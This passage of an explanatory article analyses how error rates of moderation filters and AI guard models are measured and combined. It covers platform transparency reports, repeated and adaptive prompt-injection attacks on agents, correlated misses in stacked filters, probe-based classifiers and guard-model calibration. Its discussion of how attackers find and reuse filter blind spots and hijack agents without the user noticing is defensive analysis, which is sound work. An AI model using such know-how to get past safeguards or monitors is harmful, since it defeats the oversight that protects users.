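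YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% is nearly meaningless, because only about 1% of the items in its set broke the rules. A filter that blocked nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate. A recall of 0.15% would mean that YouTube's filters caught about one violating item in 670. That seems unlikely, since YouTube reported acting on its own initiative against nearly 30 million items in the same period, so it may have defined recall differently.

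Definitions also change over time. In TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023, an error was a video or ad that TikTok reinstated after an appeal, and the error rate was about 6%. For the last quarter of 2023, TikTok defined the error rate as the proportion of videos and ads for which it overturned the original decision, and reported 1.4%. TikTok (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template took effect. These figures don't show that TikTok's filters improved more than fourfold in late 2023, or that they became ten times worse in late 2025, when reported accuracy fell to 91.8%.

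Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* defines precision as the percentage of removals that were correct. It puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two error rates describe the same mistakes, first as a share of removals and then as a share of all content. In the 2026 report, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These worldwide figures are lower than the 96% and 97% in Meta's EU reports, but the EU figures cover automated systems and come from a different period.

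Meta has also published its number of mistakes for the third quarter of 2025, which was more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram (Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*). That is about 570,000 wrong removals a day, slightly more than the 490,500 false blocks in the billion-message example.

TikTok's newest EU report covers the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, and automated systems made 94.1% of those removals without human review. If 97.6% of the automated removals were correct, as in the previous six months, then about 2.3 million were wrong, or 13,000 a day.

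The counts of actions are uncertain as well. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared this database with the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions against user content under its own rules, but the database had 0.17 million. Snapchat reported 19.79 million and LinkedIn 4.01 million, each more than 25 times the number in the database. The estimated number of errors could therefore be very different depending on which source is right.

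### Appeals as a source of error rates

Successful appeals show that a platform made mistakes, but the share of appeals that succeed isn't a false block rate. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million decisions under the Digital Services Act and that platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30%. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong, so the share of mistakes among all decisions is probably much lower than 30%.

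Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000. It could report an error rate of 30% (of appeals) or 1.5% (of removals). The second figure may be too low, because some people with good grounds for an appeal won't bother. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide, about 0.5% of uploads, and reinstated 8.36 million. The reinstated videos were 4.8% of removals but about 0.02% of uploads.

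Appeals can also reveal misses, when someone reports a post and the platform leaves it up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, covers a year of such disputes in its *Transparency Report* (2026). According to Courthouse News, the Centre overturned 70% of more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech, with rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. People cared enough about these cases to take them to an outside body, so 70% is far from a typical miss rate. But the cases include misses that a platform would not have found by checking only what it removed.

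### Why the number of errors is not the amount of harm

Suppose one filter lets through 500 messages a day, all of them insults, and another lets through five, one of which contains workable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The second makes a hundredth as many errors, but almost anyone would prefer the first, because those instructions could do more harm than a million insults. An overall miss rate doesn't show this, since a filter may do well on the common kinds of harm and badly on the rare, serious ones.

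DoorDash treats messages differently depending on their severity. Pereira explains that the system censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks an insult entirely. For a threat, it also offers the affected person a free cancellation, and in the worst cases it cancels the order itself and warns the offender. DoorDash counted incidents involving verbal abuse, which fell by roughly half after it introduced the system. This count measures harm more directly than a count of misses does, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

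False blocks also vary in how much they matter. Someone who wanted a joke can reword the request, while a nurse checking whether a dose is dangerous may need the answer at once. Some people are also blocked more often than others. A virologist who asks about pathogens all day sends many messages that resemble those the filter should stop.

Suppose the filter in the billion-message example blocks 5% of harmless messages from people in such fields, about 100 times the average rate, and that together they send 100,000 messages a day. They would get 5,000 false blocks a day, about 1% of the total, so the overall rate would hardly change if the filter treated them like everyone else. But a virologist who sends 20 messages a day would get about one false block a day. At the average rate of 0.049%, she would get one about every 100 days.

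Language may cause a similar imbalance. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same EU reports, finds that Facebook and Instagram together list 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish but three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. Spanish has many more speakers, and the number of moderators doesn't directly measure how well the filters work. But with only two moderators who speak Latvian, the platforms have few people to notice when their filters make mistakes in that language.

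The EU template requires error rates for each of the 24 official languages, partly so that people can check whether a filter wrongly blocks, say, Latvian posts more often than Spanish ones. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown, so you can't make this comparison from their reports.

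## Repeated attempts, attackers and stacked filters

Attackers try again when the filter blocks a harmful message, but the daily totals for the billion-message service don't include these retries. How much retrying helps attackers depends on whether the filter's misses are spread evenly over all attacks or concentrated in a few, and the average miss rate can be the same in both cases.

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. One errs at random, so every attempt has a 1% chance of passing, regardless of earlier attempts. The other always gives the same answer to the same request, so it always lets through the same 1% of possible attacks and blocks the rest.

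| Chance of getting through | Random errors | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, sent once | 1% | 1% |
| The same attack, sent 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| 100 different attacks, sent once each | 63% | 63% |
| An attack that has already got through, sent once more | 1% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>. Repeating a request doesn't help against the filter with the blind spot, but trying different requests works equally well against both filters. On average, an attacker needs 100 different attacks to find one that passes. If other people then use that attack a million times, about 10,000 attempts get past the filter with random errors, and all million get past the one with the blind spot. Attackers therefore search for blind spots and reuse the attacks that work.

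If an attack passes a filter with probability p, its chance of getting through at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. This chance rises more and more slowly as p increases, so for a given average p, repetition helps most when every attack has the same p and not at all when every p is 0 or 1. With an average p of 1% and 100 tries, the average chance of success is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. Real filters fall somewhere in between. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than 63%.

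### Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some evaluators now report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The table compares these results with two calculations.

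| Attempts | Measured | Every attempt has an independent 4.7% chance | 63% of targets give way 7.5% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

If attempts were independent and every target equally weak, almost every target would have fallen within 100 attempts. The last column fits much better, but two of its three rows had to fit because its two numbers, 63% and 7.5%, were calculated from those rows. Other mixtures of weak and strong targets would also fit, and some of the targets that survived 100 attempts might fall within 1,000.

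Anthropic has since stopped using that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It used a newer Gray Swan benchmark in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the test results it published with the model in July 2026. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition with 28 scenarios. The system card reports how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The last column below is again a calculation.

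| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The tests used attacks that worked on several models, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5.

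In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two models newer than Opus 5. Gray Swan has also started an independent tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's.

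Not every developer publishes such figures. The technology news site VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents, the newest from May 2026. Anthropic reported how results changed with the number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google gave no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Readers can't tell from a single score whether errors are random or come from a blind spot.

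### Counting scenarios as well as attempts

The system card for Opus 5 contains a clear example of a blind spot. In one test, the model operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The other 13 scenarios had none in 2,600 attempts.

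The average success rate of 0.54% per attempt describes neither the 13 scenarios that held nor the weak one. If every attempt had had an independent 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios instead of one. But an attacker who knew about the weak scenario could expect a 90% chance of success within 30 tries.

With one failure in only 14 scenarios, the true share of weak scenarios could be anywhere from 0.2% to 34% (the exact 95% interval). Even after 200 attempts without a success, the chance of success per attempt could be as high as about 1.5% (by the rule of three).

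Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were quite different. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so they probably also come from 14 scenarios, and a different result in one scenario would change either by about seven points. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

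The average success rate and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's coding test, adding safeguards to Claude Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. This may be chance, but someone who saw only one measure would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

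These tests give the attacker advantages that real attackers often lack. The automated attacker trained on the test scenarios themselves, and nobody cut it off after repeated failures. A company can suspend an account after, for example, five blocked requests. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 4.9% chance of getting through before the suspension. But a harmless user can also reach the limit. At the average false block rate in the billion-message example, someone who sends 20 messages a day would take over 500 days to reach it. The virologist whose messages the filter blocks 5% of the time would take five days at the same pace.

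Suspending accounts helps less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. Anthropic points out that one set of hidden instructions on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it. If Alice's assistant reads such a document, the company's records will show the attempt under Alice's name.

### Attacks adapted to the defense

A filter may do well against published attacks because its developers have seen them. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for a particular defense. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defenses for agents and broke all of them with adaptive attacks designed for each. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks also got past defenses against jailbreaks.

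Human attackers are effective too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 red-teamers sent more than 272,000 attacks to agents built on 13 leading models. They had to hijack the agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model. The benchmark in the Opus 5 system card builds on this competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in full.

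Attackers don't have to start again for each target. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's earlier contests, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks also worked on other models. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. An attacker who has spent weeks breaking the strongest model may therefore be able to break several weaker ones with little extra work.

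Training a model on known attacks helps, but training it on more attacks doesn't always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Researchers trained one copy on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks where simple attacks had succeeded against the unprotected model. The most successful new attack hijacked the copy trained on more attacks in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

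That is a small difference in a small test, but the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. If so, the larger collection mostly added reworded versions of the same attacks, much like the 10,000 prompts on ten questions in Anthropic's 2025 test.

The same researchers built a defense that rewards variety in the training attacks. Ready-made attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 tasks chosen for their weakness. The first figure is a share of attempts on ordinary tasks and the second is a share of weak tasks, so the difference doesn't mean the defense became 20 times worse when the attackers adapted. But a reader who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated what adaptive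 attackers could do.

For this reason, developers have begun to replace fixed test sets. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to search for new attacks automatically. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each of four leading models. Cost is a better measure than an average rate when the attacker can reuse a single success indefinitely.

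### Two filters instead of one

A company can add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. The effect depends on whether the company blocks a request when either filter flags it or only when both do.

Suppose that Alice's employer adds a second filter with the same 10% miss rate and 5% false block rate as the first, and that the filters' errors are independent. The table shows what to expect from 100,000 requests, 2,000 of which the assistant should not carry out.

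| Arrangement | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 200 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Block if either filter objects | 20 | 9,555 | 17% |
| Block only if both object | 380 | 245 | 87% |
| Block only if both object, with a more sensitive first filter | 218 | 980 | 65% |

If either filter can block a request, a bad request has to get past both, so the miss rate falls to 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. A harmless request also has to get past both, so the false block rate rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If a request is blocked only when both filters flag it, the false block rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, but the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%.

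Many companies save computing by using a cascade, in which the second filter runs only on requests the first one flags and can clear them. The results are the same as in the row where both filters must object, but the second filter checks only 6,700 requests instead of 100,000. The drawback is that the second filter never checks the requests the first one passes.

The usual remedy is to lower the first filter's threshold, since flagging a harmless request now takes only a little computing and doesn't bother Alice. In the last row, the first filter misses only 1% of bad requests but flags 20% of harmless ones, so the second filter checks about 21,600 requests. The cascade misses slightly more bad requests than one filter does, but it makes only a fifth as many false blocks. The company could also lower the second filter's threshold, giving up some of the reduction in false blocks to reduce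 the misses too.

Even a correct block can keep an agent from finishing its task. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, a filter called PromptGuard discarded any email or document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed from it. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, PromptGuard stopped slightly more hijackings than the researchers' own defense, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16% of the time.

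### The 2026 Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used one filter for the request and another for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past both because neither filter checked the request and the answer together. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that checks both together, which made the system more robust but required 50% more computation.

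Their next version was a cascade, in which the first filter passed about 10% of traffic on to the second. The first filter cost about a third as much to run as the second, but it accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it ran on all traffic (1/3 out of 1/3 + 0.1). Further savings therefore had to come from the first filter.

The production version uses a linear probe there. As a language model writes, it computes many numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds the results to get a number z, known as a logit. It converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50% and a logit of 3 to about 95%.

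The model has to produce the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so a single odd token could stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time during training. They also gave the most weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Weighting every token equally would therefore train the probe to flag ordinary openings.

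In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

This differs from a cascade in which the second filter alone decides. Suppose the probe scores an exchange at 0.60. The final score is about 0.14 if the classifier gives the exchange 0.01, and about 0.97 if it gives 0.999. In the second case, a plain weighted average of the probabilities would be only 0.78. Averaging logits gives a filter more influence when it is very confident, which helps only if its confidence is justified.

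In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Fewer than one in 100 escalations therefore ended in a flag. At a billion messages a day, these rates would produce 55 million escalations and 500,000 flags daily. The system used about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, and red-teamers found only the one high-risk vulnerability in it.

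### When two filters miss the same attacks

Multiplying miss rates is correct only if the filters' misses are independent. Suppose each of two filters misses a share m of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss the same attacks. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. The next table applies the formula to the 10,000 harmful messages a day in the billion-message example, for a system that blocks a message if either filter flags it.

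| Correlation | Both filters miss | Messages missed per day | Chance that the second filter misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 73 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 144 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 263 | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter halves the number of misses but leaves over ten times as many as if the filters were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves nearly three times as many. A company that multiplies the two miss rates without measuring how often both filters miss the same inputs can badly underestimate the combined miss rate. Filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same inputs.

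Cunningham and colleagues looked for such overlap in their recorded red-team exchanges by comparing how two filters ranked the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and an external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, and the researchers concluded that the probe and the classifier make more independent errors. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute.

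This is good evidence that the kind of filter matters, since all three were trained on the same kind of data. It doesn't establish how many misses they share, because two filters can rank most exchanges differently and still both fail on the same few. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which tends to make results look slightly better than they would on new attacks. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more legitimate requests like the virologist's.

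Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That would be a reason to expect the advantage to last, but a test on recorded attacks can't confirm that it will, because none of those attackers was trying to fool the probe.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about "auto mode", a set of safeguards for agents that includes a permission classifier described in a later section. One layer checks incoming data and another checks outgoing actions, and the Opus 5 system card says that the two "fail independently". In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. This is a strong result, but it doesn't measure independence, and by the rule of three it is compatible with up to 2.3% of such scenarios being vulnerable. Checking different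 things should make the layers less likely to miss the same attacks, but an email that reads like a routine request from Alice's accountant may lead to an action that also looks routine.

An attacker can also make two filters' misses overlap more than they do in a random sample of attacks. If each filter misses 5% of attacks in a test and the misses are independent, both filters will miss the same 0.25% of attacks. An attacker who tries different attacks at random will find one of these after 400 attempts on average and can then reuse it. The second filter is valuable because it makes the search 20 times longer, but it doesn't reduce the attacker's success rate afterwards.

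### Whether a weaker filter can catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects cannot have a miss rate of zero.

Their theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a source of adversarial prompts, which takes about as long to run, and a language model that those prompts can cause to produce harmful output. No filter significantly faster than that model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The filter must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, since it could otherwise catch every attack by rejecting everything.

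The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are mathematical problems that take a set number of steps to solve, where each step depends on the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. Cryptographers generally consider the assumption plausible, but nobody has proved it. The model in the proof has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so only the model has access to what the solution reveals.

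Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary, since one could use the filter instead. That argument seems too strong for a cascade, where a company may be willing to run an expensive filter on 5% of its traffic. But the theorem still matters if the cascade's first stage is a fast filter that reads only the prompt, because that filter can't reliably decide which prompts to escalate, and the expensive filter never checks the prompts that the fast one lets through.

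The theorem proves that some model has this weakness, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports the predicted weakness in deployed systems with unmodified models. Neither result gives a miss rate, so a filter could be subject to the theorem and still stop nearly all the attacks people actually send.

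The theorem also doesn't directly cover Anthropic's probe, which reads the results of the model's own computation and not just the prompt. If the model has worked out what a disguised request means, its activations may contain that information with no extra computation needed. The theorem doesn't establish whether a probe can always find it there. The theorem doesn't apply to a permission check on Alice's account either, because the check looks up a grant and doesn't have to tell innocent prompts from adversarial ones.

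## Turning a score into a decision

Alice's email scored 0.31, and her employer blocks only emails that score above 0.80, so the email went out. To judge whether 0.80 is a sensible threshold, her employer needs to know how often emails with a given score turn out to be bad, and how much harm each kind of error does.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Formally, a filter is calibrated if, for every score s,

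P(harmful | score = s) = s

Few items have exactly the same score, so testers sort labelled items into bins of similar scores. In each bin, they compare the mean score with the share of items that are harmful. A reliability diagram plots this share against the mean score. A calibrated filter's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the filter overstates the risk.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

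ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |share harmful − mean score|

The table shows invented results for 10,000 emails.

| Scores | Emails | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The ECE is low, at 1.8%, even though only 70% of the emails in the top bin are harmful and their scores imply 95%. That gap barely affects the average because the bin holds only 2% of the emails. In the bottom bin the gap is only one percentage point, but the bin contains 270 harmful emails instead of the 180 its scores imply. Those 270 are over a third of the 732 harmful emails in the whole set.

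Research on guard models often uses a version of ECE that can hide even more miscalibration. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines confidence as the probability a model gives to its own verdict, so a 0.05 probability of harm counts as 95% confidence in "safe". This puts the top and bottom rows of the table into one bin. The bin's mean confidence is 97.9% and its accuracy is 96.4%, so the 25-point gap shrinks to 1.5 points.

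A low ECE doesn't make a filter useful, either. A filter that gave all 10,000 emails a score of 0.0732 would have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't tell any of them apart.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found something close to this when testing Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, a prompt injection detector, on 60 documents with scams or misinformation hidden in them and 778 ordinary ones. Its ECE was 6.2%, although it gave the 60 attacks an average score of only about 0.09. A detector that scored every document 0 would have had an ECE of 7.2%, since 7.2% of the documents were attacks.

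The scores were still useful. At a threshold of 0.004, the detector caught 47 of the 60 attacks and blocked 14.5% of the ordinary documents. A badly calibrated filter can therefore be worth using if its users set the threshold by testing and don't treat the scores as probabilities.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose a filter is calibrated and gives an item a probability p of being harmful. Let C<sub>fb</sub> be the cost of a false block and C<sub>m</sub> the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>fb</sub>, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C<sub>m</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when

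p × C<sub>m</sub> > (1 − p) × C<sub>fb</sub>

which rearranges to

p > C<sub>fb</sub> ÷ (C<sub>fb</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>)

If removing a harmless post from a forum is three times as bad as leaving a rude one up, because its author complains and a moderator has to review the case, while readers can report a rude post, the threshold for removal is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75.

For a $5,000 bank transfer, a false block might cost $10 for a phone call and a short delay, and a miss might lose the full amount. The threshold for blocking is then 10 ÷ 5,010, or about 0.2%. It would be about 17% for a $50 transfer and 0.02% for a $50,000 transfer, so a bank that uses one threshold for every transfer will be too strict with small ones or too lax with large ones.

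The formula can also be used to work out how bad a threshold assumes each error to be. If Alice's employer has a calibrated filter and blocks only above 0.80, the employer is treating a false block as four times as bad as a miss. That is hard to defend for files that contain medical histories. If a miss were 50 times as bad as a false block, the threshold would be about 0.02, and the filter would have stopped Alice's email.

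Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, describes two older systems with opposite priorities. Gmail's users hated losing a real email more than they minded deleting some spam, so the developers accepted a miss rate of 0.1% to get the false block rate down to 0.05%. When someone claims to have lost access to an account, letting in a hacker is far worse than turning away the owner, so the classifier has to be cautious. (Bursztein calls the hacker's entry a "false positive", but uses the same term for a real email in the spam folder. The first is a miss and the second a false block.)

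Low thresholds are difficult to check. The table above puts the bank's 0.2% in the same bin as everything else below 20%. By the rule of three, the bank would have to investigate 1,500 of the transfers it lets through, and find nothing wrong, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% are bad. If a miss were a million times as harmful as a false block, it would have to investigate about three million. As the potential harm from a miss grows, the decision depends more on tiny probabilities that nobody has verified.

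### Correcting for prevalence

Developers often calibrate filters on test sets in which about half the items are harmful. The same score means something else in real traffic, for the reason behind the base-rate problem. The correction is easiest with odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

real odds = test odds × (odds of harm in real traffic ÷ odds of harm in the test set)

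If a filter is calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. Where only one item in 10,000 is harmful, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

| Score on a half-harmful test set | Real probability if 1 in 100 is harmful | Real probability if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
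|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 91% |

For the bank, the two adjustments move the threshold in opposite directions. The costs lower the threshold for a $5,000 transfer to a real probability of 0.2%. If one transfer in 10,000 is bad, that probability corresponds to a score of 0.95 on the half-harmful test set. The bank should let a $5,000 transfer with a score of 0.9 go ahead, because the expected loss is 0.09% of $5,000, or $4.50, which is less than the roughly $10 it would cost to hold it. The bank should hold a $50,000 transfer with the same score.

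The correction assumes that real traffic differs from the test set only in its proportion of harmful items, and that harmful and harmless items each score as they do in the test set. It also requires an estimate of that proportion. When harm is rare, an estimate ten times too low makes the corrected probability about ten times too low.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) openly states that its filter, LLaDA-Guard, assumes the labels "unsafe" and "safe" are equally common. The filter compares how well a text fits each label and uses this assumption to convert the difference into a probability. A company whose traffic is nearly all harmless would have to correct every score.

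### How well calibrated guard models are

Lek and colleagues compared their own model, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 other guard models on seven public datasets. Average ECE ranged from 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for the worst model. The table shows six of the models. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. An error made with 90% confidence has a loss of 2.3, and one made with 99.99% confidence has a loss of 9.2.

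| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest on one dataset | Highest on one dataset | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% | 0.47 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 3.5% | 30.5% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% | 0.63 |

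All six models did best on the same dataset, with an ECE below 4%, and each was at least eight times worse on some other dataset. A developer could truthfully call any of them well calibrated by reporting only the best result. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that it made more of its errors with near certainty.

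Developers can improve calibration with little computation by using temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on labelled data. With a constant of 2, a logit of 3 becomes 1.5 and the score falls from 95% to 82%. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) reports that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of his own guard model from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help a filter that ranks items badly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that several detectors have the same weakness as MTK, in that they rank items well but detect attacks poorly at low false block rates. The paper leaves open whether temperature scaling would solve this. Scaling could correct a badly placed threshold, but it can't raise the detection rate at a given false block rate, because the same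 harmless items would still outscore the same attacks.

Scores can also be so extreme that moving the threshold between 0 and 1 changes almost nothing. Na compared his model with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were practically 0 or 1. When he allowed only 1% false blocks, that model kept about a tenth of its recall.

A well-calibrated guard can still make many errors. Na also ran his own guard after every sentence of an answer, stopping the answer if the score reached 0.5. It interrupted 95% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

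### Confidence stated in words

A company can also ask a general language model how sure it is and use the reply as a score. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A single correction for all tasks would therefore make some scores worse.

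ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline for random guessing. This can happen to a fairly accurate model. If it is right 70% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure, its Brier score is 0.27. It would get 0.25, which is better, by always saying 50%.

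The confidence that small models state may give almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Models also rate their own work too highly. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. An agent that rates its own proposed action may well have the same bias.

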